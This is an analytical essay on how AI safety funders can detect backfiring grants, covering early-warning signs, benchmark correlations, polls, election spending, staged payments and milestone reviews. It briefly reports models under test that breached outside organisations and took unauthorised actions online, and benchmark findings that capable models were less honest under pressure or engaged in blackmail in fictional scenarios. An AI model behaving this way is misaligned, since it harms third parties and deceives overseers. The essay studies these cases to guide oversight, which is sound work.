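### Signs a grantee can change

Pherson Associates warns that the people being observed learn the indicators and adapt. A grantee who wants another grant has a reason to report good news, even if they don't mean to deceive anyone. Only two of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters checked gave a response rate for the survey behind their main claims, so outsiders can't tell how many unhappy or unsuccessful participants didn't answer.

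If a grantee can keep half of the true alarms from reaching the fund, the sensitivity drops from 60% to 30%, and hearing no alarm lowers the probability of harm only to 12%, instead of 7%. Public records that the grantee doesn't control are safer. For a comparison with rejected applicants, commenters suggested publishing the analysis plan before anyone sees the data and having the outcomes classified by someone who doesn't know which applicants were accepted. Otherwise, a programme could run the analysis privately and share it only if the result is flattering.

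### Forecasts made before the grant

Some projects have no rejected applicants or well-matched topic to compare against. The fund can still record beforehand what it expects to happen with and without the grant, then compare those expectations with later events.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began recording numerical predictions about grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reviews the results. Each grant write-up has an optional section where staff can turn "expectations or worries" from the write-up into predictions. By March 2022, they had made 2,850 predictions and marked 743 as true or false. Their average Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

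Prieto cautions that the same person usually writes and scores a prediction, and that most predictions take seconds or minutes to make. The form mentions worries, but none of his seven examples predicts a backfire. They all concern things the funder hoped for or planned, such as a grantee hiring staff.

Events that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell rated unlikely happened more often than they predicted. Open Philanthropy's predictions in the 0–10% range averaged 6%, but 12% of them came true. GiveWell had results for 198 of the 660 predictions it made from 2021 to 2023. Of those 198, the ones in the 10–20% range averaged 17%, but 25% came true. Forecasts of harm may not share this error, but a fund that rates many backfires as very unlikely should check whether its own forecasts do.

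A forecast that depends on whether a fund makes a grant can mislead in another way, because the decision itself is evidence about the project. Suppose half of all applicants are careful and half are careless. A careful team has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident without a grant and 4% with one. For a careless team, the chances are 30% and 40%. If the fund can usually tell them apart, and supports 90% of the careful teams and 10% of the careless ones, the results are:

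- chance of an incident if the fund makes the grant = (0.9 × 4%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 7.6%
- chance of an incident if it doesn't = (0.1 × 2%) + (0.9 × 30%) = 27.2%

Grants seem to prevent incidents, even though they make incidents more likely for both kinds of team. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, makes this objection to using prediction markets for decisions. A market can estimate what will happen if people observe a decision, which isn't the same as what the decision will cause. Dynomight would treat such forecasts as useful but doubtful evidence, like observational statistics.

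In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that the bias arises when the decision-maker learns something new after people have made their forecasts. He recommends announcing when the decision will happen, letting insiders take part, or making some decisions at random. A fund could follow this advice by giving forecasters the investigator's full notes and asking for their estimates just before it decides. It could also choose among borderline applications by lottery.

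### FutureSearch's forecasts of AI safety grants

In August 2026, FutureSearch published *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, an attempt to forecast the effect of funding particular AI safety projects. FutureSearch sells the forecasting tool it used, so the exercise is also an advertisement. It covered 18 proposals at three funding levels each and cost $57 to run. For each proposal, the AI forecaster estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, outsiders would take up the project's new work in a way that took substantial resources and was publicly documented.

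Here are four of the results:

| Proposal and full amount | Outcome | Nothing | Part | Full amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, $1 million | 250 parliamentarians outside the United States back its campaign statements | 39% | 54% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab, $2.47 million | An outside body uses, tests or cites its methods for proving how a model was trained | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Transluce, $1.96 million | Two AI labs or government institutes document using its tools in official tests | 21% | 25% | 31% |
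| Timaeus, $589,000 | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% | 49% |

"Nothing" means that this donor gives nothing, though others may still give. Money adds little for Timaeus because it has merged into Resolution, which already has its large grant from Coefficient Giving.

FutureSearch also asked a standard AI agent, Claude Code, about three of the proposals. With no donation, the agent gave ControlAI a 55% chance, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's forecaster, and GPAI Policy Lab 28%, compared with 11%. The 17-point gap for GPAI Policy Lab is larger than the predicted effect of giving it $2.47 million. By FutureSearch's own account, its forecaster has beaten other agents on thousands of questions, but none of these forecasts can be fully checked before the end of 2028. Even then, each project will have received only one amount of money, so nobody will see what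 would have happened with the other two amounts.

Every outcome FutureSearch forecasts is something the applicant wants. FutureSearch admits that red flags get too little attention if they barely change the chance of that outcome. If ControlAI's preferred policies turned out to be harmful, winning over more parliamentarians would make things worse, but the forecast would still count it as success.

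A fund could ask the same kind of question about a harm, such as a policy campaign's risk of backlash: "By 31 December 2027, will at least ten legislators who have supported AI safety bills publicly oppose one and blame this campaign?" Suppose the probability is 3% with no grant, 5% with half the money and 9% with all of it. The full grant then adds 6 percentage points to the risk. If such a backlash would do 50 points of harm, the fund should subtract 3 points from the campaign's expected effect.

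The wording of a question affects how much the fund can infer when no sign of backfire appears. FutureSearch often lowered its estimates because governments and AI companies rarely give outside groups formal credit for their work. Legislators who change sides may be similarly reluctant to explain why. A question that counts only legislators who blame the campaign will produce few false alarms but may miss most of the harm. Dropping that requirement would catch more cases, but the fund would need a matched topic for comparison to judge whether the campaign was responsible.

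### Setting the threshold before paying

After a fund makes a grant, the investigator who recommended it has a reason to explain away bad news, and a colleague who opposed it has a reason to look for some. Both will usually find evidence for their view. If the fund watches ten unrelated signs, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, a harmless project has a 65% chance of setting off at least one, which the opponent can cite while the investigator cites the signs that didn't go off.

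Deciding beforehand what counts as an alarm makes this harder. It also makes the fund choose between catching more harm and raising fewer false alarms. Suppose the fund compares support for AI rules with support for the matched topic. A gap of at least 3 points might appear in 80% of harmful campaigns and 30% of harmless ones, and a gap of at least 6 points in 50% and 5%. If the fund starts with a 15% probability of harm, a gap of at least 3 points raises it to 32%, and a gap of at least 6 points raises it to 64%.

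The fund can use both thresholds if it also writes down its response to each. At a gap of 3 points, it might get an outside review within two weeks, which costs little if the alarm is false. At a gap of 6 points, it might hold back the next payment. Open Philanthropy's form, as Prieto describes it, has columns for confidence, prediction, date and score, but none for what the funder will do if a worry comes true.

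The written rule should also name the source of the data, the date of the check and the person who will judge the result, preferably someone who didn't recommend the grant. If the data won't be ready on that date, the fund should record the result as missing, because counting it as no sign of harm would make the project look safer than the evidence supports.

Telling the grantee about the thresholds is fairer and gives it a chance to fix problems early, but it also makes the sign easier to game. The fund can share the thresholds more safely when the grantee can't improve the sign without reducing the harm. For example, legislators' votes are harder for a campaign to game than their complaints, which it can easily stop logging.

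## Early signs to watch for each kind of project

Thresholds are useful only if the fund measures something that would reveal harm, and the right measure depends on the project. Harm from a training method and harm from a policy campaign show up in different places and after different delays.

### Uptake of technical research

The main fear about technical research is that it will make AI systems more capable. The most direct sign is other people using the work for that purpose. A grantmaker can look up the papers that cite a new training method and count how many use it to improve general performance. Companies also sometimes name the methods they used when they announce a product or publish a report on a new model.

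Researchers can pick up a useful method within months, but its effect on products may take much longer to appear. RLHF took about five years to get from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, so a fund that stopped checking after two years would have missed the effect on products that people now argue about. Companies also keep many training methods secret, so hearing nothing from them is only weakly reassuring.

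A safety method has to be adopted to do any good, so what people use it for matters more than how many use it. Suppose 50 papers use the method in its first year, 20 of them to improve performance. If the usual figure for similar methods is about 5 in 50, the fund should find out why this one is different.

Papers can also exaggerate a method's importance. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* doubted that interpretability had yet led to any major capabilities advance that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and wouldn't treat a paper introducing a technique as the main evidence that it works. The commenter also thought that until there are strong results, what a lab pursues depends heavily on chance, such as what appeals to its leaders and which researchers are free. A dangerous method could therefore go unused for years and then spread quickly.

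*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* scored safety papers by how much they depend on advances in capabilities. The share that depended on the most advanced models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. A funder worried about harm instead needs to know how much capabilities work depends on safety papers, and could apply the same kind of scoring to the papers that cite a grantee.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

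The fund can check for another sign before it pays anything. Grantees often propose to raise a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard test of some safety property. If more capable models nearly always score higher on that benchmark, a better score doesn't show that the project has made anything safer.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how common this problem was. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They weighted the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score accounted for about 71% of it. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

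Here are some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced models) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
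| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to get around safeguards | −43% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They also warned that researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

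If a project's safety score correlates highly with model capability, the problem may simply go away as models improve, in which case the grant achieves little but doesn't necessarily do harm. The project is more worrying if its method raises the score by making the model more capable.

The fund can check whether a safety gain comes from added capability by asking the grantee to test the same model with and without the method, and to report both safety and capability. Suppose the safety score rises from 60 to 70 and the capability score from 50 to 58. If models that are 8 points more capable usually score 9 points higher on safety, the method has added only about 1 point more safety than the capability gain would normally bring.

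The models in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old, but some later work found similar patterns. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model claimed under pressure with its answers to neutral questions about the same fact. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but less honest (−60%). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. Several gave preliminary evidence that more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own.

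Other results depend heavily on which models researchers test. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran agent benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models with more general knowledge tended to be better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of 60%) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−44%). When the researchers expanded the second comparison from 21 models to 40, the correlation shrank to −16%, but the estimates were too uncertain to be sure it had changed.

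They also found that an apparent trade-off among seven models disappeared when they looked at 18. Among the seven, models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks. The correlation between the two safety scores was −64% for the seven models and 2% for the 18. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports a reversal between two generations of Google's Gemini models. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in the 2.5 generation (1.94 against 1.71), but slightly less so in the next (1.46 against 1.53).

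So a fund shouldn't judge a benchmark today by a correlation from 2024. It can ask the applicant for a recent figure based on a few dozen models. It should also check how the benchmark calculates its scores. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues tested, models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the headline measure, beating five of the 21 real models.

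### Polls and the partisan gap

A policy campaign can turn one party against AI regulation. The obvious early sign is a widening gap between Republicans and Democrats in polls, provided that the pollster asks the same question each time. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share of each party's supporters who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

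| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

A fund that started tracking concern in 2025 would see the parties moving apart, but one that started in 2021 would see that the gap between them had reversed and shrunk by half. Most of the recent change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern has risen from 45% to 63% since 2023, and conservative Republicans, whose concern has fallen by 14 points over the same period.

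Worrying about AI is different from wanting the government to regulate it, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans on regulation depends on the question. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In the Program for Public Consultation's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favoured a new federal agency for AI. The gap was much larger in a national poll covered by Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, where about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans agreed that AI was moving too fast.

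Comparing different polls can easily create a false trend. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans nationally wanted strict regulation, a gap of 12 points. In *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026), 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more, a gap of 21 points. But the Georgia poll covered likely voters in one state and asked them to choose between government regulation and companies regulating themselves.

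A poll also measures the gap between parties less precisely than it measures overall opinion. If a poll of 1,000 people includes about 450 from each party, the margin of error on a gap like Georgia's is roughly 6 points, and one campaign is unlikely to move opinion that much. Annual national polls are also slow, so a fund with a large campaign might pay for its own poll every few months where the campaign is active.

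Even a real change in the gap between the parties may have little to do with safety advocates. President Trump opposes slowing AI development, which may have influenced his supporters, and candidates from both parties have been arguing about data centres and jobs. Majorities of both parties still favour regulation in most of these polls, so there is no sign yet of a general Republican backlash against it.

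### Industry spending and the 2026 elections

A campaign may also provoke the AI industry into spending against it. The largest example is Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (groups that raise and spend money on elections). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network launched in August 2025 and copied a model the cryptocurrency industry had used. Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, reported that the network wanted federal AI rules instead of state ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

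Supporters of regulation organised too. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First. Its political action committee raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

Both sides claimed success after the November 2026 elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled.

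These success rates (59% and 85%) are a poor measure of which side had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) point out in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* that both groups also mostly avoided supporting candidates directly in the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, which HR NEWS summarised just before election day, found that the two biggest AI networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

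The primaries are more informative. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Two other architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in November with Public First's help.

Safety advocates probably bear some responsibility for the fight over Bores. Leading the Future opposes state AI laws and made Bores, a prominent supporter of one, its first major target, so it might have left him alone if nobody had pushed for that law. But AI companies would probably have organised anyway, because they have a great deal of money at stake. Gold reports that Meta started a separate political action committee, partly to counter state regulation.

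It is much harder to credit or blame safety advocates for the general election results. Democrats did well nationally, and voters were angry about data centres. In South Carolina, a group linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. A funder can't tell from that result whether voters rejected the AI industry, the candidate or the president's party. Elon Musk's election spending also exceeded $445 million, far more than both AI networks spent combined.

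High industry spending is also ambiguous because companies have more reason to fight a campaign that looks likely to succeed. The same $8 million could mean that a campaign has backfired or that it is working. The fund would have much better evidence of harm if several other legislators who had planned to sponsor AI bills dropped them and mentioned Bores's defeat.

Federal election filings usually show within a few months who has given and spent money. They are incomplete, though, because Leading the Future's network includes a non-profit that can run advertisements about political issues without naming its donors.

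### Laws that block stricter ones

A campaign for a strict state law can also lead opponents to seek a weak federal law that overrides it (pre-emption). In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. According to Eichen and colleagues, states that passed laws regulating AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding. Many state officials from both parties objected, including 17 Republican governors, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium hours before passing the bill.

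That attempt at pre-emption failed badly, partly because it threatened laws with support in both parties. Safety advocates weren't its only cause, since AI companies feared state regulation in general. To judge whether a campaign for a state law contributed to a pre-emption bill, a fund can look at what the bill's sponsors and lobbyists say. If they keep citing that law as the reason for overriding all state laws, the campaign has probably made pre-emption more likely.

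This could make the campaign harmful, depending on what else the federal law would remove. Suppose existing state laws do 15 points of good, and a new one would add 10. A weak federal law would pre-empt them all and do only 4 points of good. If the chance of pre-emption is 20% without the new state law, the expected total is 12.8 points (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 4). The new state law is still worth passing unless it raises that chance above about 58%.

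Pre-emption bills are easy to monitor because Congress publishes their text, but supporters can add a pre-emption provision to a larger bill at short notice. A voluntary agreement can have a similar effect if legislators treat it as a reason to wait. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord under which, he said, the companies would "self-police". A fund could check whether opponents of new AI bills start citing the accord.

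### Where graduates of training programmes work

Training programmes can do harm by preparing people for jobs that make AI systems more capable. Grantmakers can track the share of graduates in such jobs one and two years later, ideally comparing it with the share among applicants who narrowly missed a place. Checking twice is useful because a graduate may join an AI company's safety team and then move to a different team.

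The research fellowship MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. By mid-2024, 72 of them (46%) had replied. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned), and 29% did alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities.

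That is somewhat reassuring, but about 85 alumni didn't reply in time. If 10% of them worked on capabilities, the share for all alumni would be about 6%, more than four times the published figure. According to *MATS alumni impact analysis*, two more alumni with capabilities jobs completed the survey in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics, but MATS listed them for transparency.

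These cases also show that a job can be hard to classify. Two of the three people worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and one of them described the job as "Alignment and pretraining". The third worked on start-ups intended to improve AI safety. A fund has to decide in advance whether to count jobs like these.

The survey also combines results from people who had graduated about two years earlier and less than a year earlier, so it can't show whether graduates drift towards capabilities work. A larger MATS survey in 2025 had 123 respondents, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that they chose whether to take part and were disproportionately engaged and successful.

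A fund can cheaply avoid missing replies for most graduates by looking up their public profiles 12 and 24 months after the programme. Some job titles will still be vague, and a graduate taking a capabilities job isn't always a large harm, since the company might otherwise have hired someone almost as good. Small programmes would also still need to pool their results.

### Tests that harm outsiders

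A project that tests AI systems can do direct harm if a model leaves the test environment and interferes with someone else's computers. The earliest sign is unexpected internet traffic in the tester's logs. If the tester misses it, the first sign may be a complaint from the affected organisation.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations or taken unauthorised actions online. These were company and government tests, but a grantee running similar tests could make the same mistakes. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three organisations had been breached in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

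The public therefore learned of the earliest of those tests within about four months. A political backlash or a change in graduates' careers would usually take much longer to become clear, and a four-month delay leaves most of a two-year horizon for preventing a repeat. A break-in is also strong evidence of harm, because it doesn't take a comparison group to show that a test shouldn't have broken into a real organisation. The testing project as a whole may still do more good than harm, since the same tests may reveal a dangerous ability before release.

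The disclosed cases aren't a fair sample, though. They leave out any case where a model reached an outside system and nobody noticed, and a tester who fears bad publicity may keep quiet about a small incident. The fund can make incidents harder to hide by having someone outside the project check the network logs.

Public databases are less useful. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that the AI Incident Database listed more than 260 cases in 2026 of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. That total covers far more than testing, and it can rise simply because people report more incidents.

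### Test results that reassure people too much

A safe test can still do harm if people treat its results as proof of more than it measured. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks the designers had chosen in advance. Only 34% specified which risks they did and didn't cover, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, which don't distinguish a trivial failure from a dangerous one.

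A model can also get a good safety score because it lacks capability. AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues examined, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries to do harm but fails scores as safe, even though a more capable model with the same behaviour might succeed.

Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting test results for how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests in a test on self-harm and 95.1% in a test on hate and toxicity. About 5 in 10,000 real conversations involved self-harm, compared with 14 in 10,000 for hate or toxicity. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model failed to refuse gives about 1 unsafe response per 100,000 conversations for self-harm and 7 for hate and toxicity.

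The fund can check whether people are overstating a result by collecting the company announcements, news articles and policy documents that cite it in the first six months. Someone who didn't work on the test can then compare each claim with what the test covered. Suppose 9 of 30 documents call a model "safe" based on a test that covered only cyberattacks. That is clear evidence of false reassurance, but the fund would still need to find out whether anyone acted on it, for example by releasing the model sooner or dropping a planned inspection.

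A company may overstate a test result on the day it releases a model, but officials may take a year or more to write the result into a rule. Grantees can easily add warnings to their own reports, so the fund should judge the test by how other people describe it.

### How the signs compare

The grades in this table are the author's judgement, not measurements. "Fast" means the sign usually appears within six months, "medium" within 6 to 18 months, and "slow" after 18 months. Diagnostic value is how much the sign, taken alone, should change the estimated probability of harm.

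| Sign | Speed | Diagnostic value | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities papers use the grantee's method | Medium | Medium | Low, because other researchers write the papers |
| AI products use the method to improve performance | Slow | High | Low for the grantee, but companies can keep it secret |
| The project's main safety benchmark tracks capability | Fast, and often known before payment | Low for harm, higher for wasted money | High, because the grantee can choose the benchmark |
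| The partisan gap in polls widens | Medium | Low | Low if the question stays the same |
| The industry spends more against AI regulation | Fast | Low | Medium, because some donors can stay anonymous |
| Legislators propose a weak law that blocks stricter ones | Medium | Medium, or high if they cite the campaign | Low |
| More graduates than near misses work on capabilities | Slow | Medium, or high with pooled data | High with surveys, low with public profiles |
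| A model under test reaches outside systems | Fast | High | Medium, because the tester controls the logs |
| People cite test results as proof of more than the test covered | Medium | Medium | Low if an outsider checks the claims |

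## Reversible projects and staged payments

Finding out that a project is backfiring helps a fund only if the fund can still act. It can stop paying, and it can sometimes repair the damage, but stopping payment doesn't undo harm already done. For example, if a fund stops paying for a training programme, the graduates still know what they were taught.

### The cost of going back

A project is more reversible the less it takes to restore the situation that existed before it. Restoring that situation can require money, staff time and political favours, and the attempt may fail.

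Suppose a fund helps to pass a rule that does 10 points of harm a year and would last four years. The fund notices the harm after one year. If a repeal campaign takes effort worth 12 points and is sure to succeed, the total loss is 22 points instead of 40. If the campaign has only a 50% chance, the expected loss is 37 points (10 + 12 + half of the remaining 30), only 3 points less than if the fund left the rule alone.

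The costs in this table are rough judgements about typical cases:

| Project | What remains when the money stops | Cost of going back |
|---|---|---|
| Private pilot | Very little, if the participants keep it confidential | Low |
| New organisation | Its staff, its reputation and perhaps other donors | Moderate at first, higher once it can survive alone |
| Trained cohort | Graduates keep their skills, contacts and jobs | High, though some may accept an offer of different work |
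| Public campaign | Changed opinions, new allies and new enemies | High, and a second campaign may make things worse |
| Statute | The law stays in force | High, because legislators have to amend or repeal it |
| Published method | Anyone can keep using it | Too high to be realistic |

A project can suddenly become harder to reverse. A small team can easily abandon the training method from the earlier examples while testing it in private, but not after putting it online. So a fund that wants a real chance to stop the project should review it before publication, even if that isn't halfway through the budget.

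Good effects can be irreversible too. A law that opponents can't easily repeal is worth more if it turns out well, so a fund that always prefers reversible projects will miss lasting benefits. Sometimes the fund can ask for a compromise, such as a law that expires after three years unless legislators renew it.

Suppose a law would last ten years, with a 60% chance of doing 5 points of good a year and a 40% chance of doing 5 points of harm a year. Its expected effect is +10 points. If legislators would renew 80% of good laws and 40% of bad ones, an expiry date after three years raises the expected effect to 14.2 points. If they would renew only 50% of good laws and still 40% of bad ones, the expiry date lowers the expected effect to 7.9 points.

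Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, describes a grant whose effects may have continued after the payments ended. Open Philanthropy had supported a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The programme placed 58 farmers in 2016 against a goal of 150, and Open Philanthropy decided not to renew the grant, largely because of this shortfall. Two of the participating farms then secured visas for another 59 Haitian farmers. This effect was beneficial, but harmful effects can also continue after funding ends.

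### Option value and closing windows

Keeping a decision open is valuable if the fund expects to learn something that could change the decision. This value, called option value, is the expected result of deciding later, with the new information, minus the expected result of deciding now.

If a project is worth +10 points when good and −10 when harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful, funding it in full now has an expected value of 4.0 points (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). If the fund could first run a cheap test that flags 60% of harmful projects and 10% of good ones, and pay only if the project passed, the project would have a 63% chance of being good and passing and a 12% chance of being harmful and passing. Waiting for the test would therefore have an expected value of 5.1 points (0.63 × 10 − 0.12 × 10). The option value is the 1.1-point gain over funding the project now.

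This assumes that the project can still go ahead after the test. If the opportunity might close first, waiting is better only when the chance that it stays open is above about 78% (4.0 ÷ 5.1). That chance falls to 78% in about a year if the opportunity has a 2% chance of closing each month, and in less than five months if the monthly chance is 5%.

Waiting can therefore be as irreversible as acting. If a legislature will vote on a bill in March, a fund that waits until June to decide whether to support a campaign on that bill has in effect turned the campaign down. A funder who expects transformative AI within two years will think many opportunities are like this, because a method that researchers could test and companies could adopt next year may be useless the year after.

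In its advice on whether to give now or later, Rethink Priorities thinks risk-neutral donors should consider saving a decent share of their money, because AI may bring better giving opportunities and large investment returns. But it warns that savings can lose value and donors' motivation can fade, and it advises people concerned about AI safety to give more now.

Its Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other funds, keeps some options open by holding back part of its money. When a recipient has strong opportunities ready, the fund aims to pay within eight weeks of receiving a donation. But the recommended amount can be several times a recipient's current budget, so the fund holds some of the money until it sees which opportunities come up. It may also wait for an update to its model. Its published reasons for waiting are how much money recipients can use and how good the information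 is, not specifically the risk of backfire. However, the fund says it may reduce a recipient's share or drop the recipient if the recipient's conduct changes or experts raise concerns.

### Paying in two halves

Staged funding lets a project start while the fund keeps part of the decision open. Suppose the fund pays for half of the same project, checks an indicator with the same error rates, and pays the other half only if there is no alarm. Each half produces half of the project's total benefit or harm:

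| Project | Indicator | Probability | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Silent | 63% | +10 | +6.30 |
| Good | Alarm | 7% | +5 | +0.35 |
| Harmful | Alarm | 18% | −5 | −0.90 |
| Harmful | Silent | 12% | −10 | −1.20 |

The total is 4.55 points, compared with 4.0 for paying everything at once. An alarm raises the probability of harm from 30% to 72%, so the second half would have an expected effect of −2.2 points and the fund is right to stop. Alarms occur in 25% of cases, so stopping after them gains an average of 0.55 points (25% of 2.2).

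The fund can do a little better if it has another use for the money it saves. If half the budget would do 1.5 points of good elsewhere, staging gains about 0.4 points more.

But staging can also make a good project worse. Staff may leave because their jobs aren't secure, or the team may lose a month preparing for the review. The good outcome still contributes 6.65 points after allowing for false alarms (6.30 + 0.35). If staging reduces that by more than about 8%, without making the harmful outcome less harmful, staging's benefit disappears. If the losses affect only the second half of the project, the limit is about 17%.

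The timing of the harm matters even more:

| When the harm happens | Value of staging |
|---|---|
| All after the review | 5.45 |
| Half before and half after | 4.55 |
| All before the review | 3.65 |

In the last case, stopping prevents no harm and sometimes ends a good project. Staged funding scores higher than the 4.0 points from full funding only if at least about a fifth of the harm would happen after the review. If publishing a training method is what causes the harm, a review one week after publication is too late to prevent that harm.

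Signs of harm also have to appear in time for the fund to stop paying. If most of the harm is slow to show and the indicator's sensitivity is only 20%, stopping at every alarm gives 3.95 points, slightly less than full funding. An alarm then raises the probability of harm only to 46%, so the fund would do better to ignore it and pay. Since the result of a review can't change that decision, the fund shouldn't require one.

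### Payment on milestones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they submit reports on their milestones, according to its *How to apply*. It may make one advance payment in exceptional circumstances, and it reviews a final report to check whether the project achieved what both sides agreed. AISI says its Alignment Project gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, with up to £1 million available to each.

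Another AISI programme, the Challenge Fund, started with stricter terms. In June 2025, AISI paid only at the end of a project, after approving a final evaluation report. By May 2026, it had switched to monthly payments in arrears.

A team that spends £50,000 a month for a year would need £600,000 of its own under the first arrangement, but perhaps £50,000–100,000 under the second. Universities can usually cover either amount. A new non-profit may not be able to, so late payment can exclude small teams whether or not their projects are dangerous.

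Paying in arrears protects the funder's money well, but the usual milestones show only whether a team did the work. A team can publish its training method on schedule, pass every review and still speed up dangerous AI development. Projects that do harm because they succeed may even be less likely to miss a deadline.

Suppose good projects miss the halfway milestone 20% of the time and harmful ones 10% of the time. If the fund stops paying whenever a team misses it, and the late projects would have recovered, the example project is worth 3.45 points, compared with 4.0 under full funding. A milestone meant to catch harmful projects has to measure something other than whether the team is on schedule, such as who is using the method and for what.

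### ARIA's stage gates

A stage gate is a planned review at which a funder decides whether a project should enter its next phase. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, uses stage gates in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in 2024 as an effort to give mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for teams to build the programme's software and user interfaces, offered £14.2 million for three to six teams over 27 to 30 months. ARIA awards the money for the full period, but each team faces a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. This decision is meant to change a project's direction if necessary, or close the project if it has no viable way forward. Teams also report their progress and costs every quarter.

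To pass the gate, software teams have to show that they can find out and define what the software needs to do, and interface teams have to design and test a small set of interfaces. These are good tests of whether a team should receive more money, but they wouldn't show whether the finished tools could be misused.

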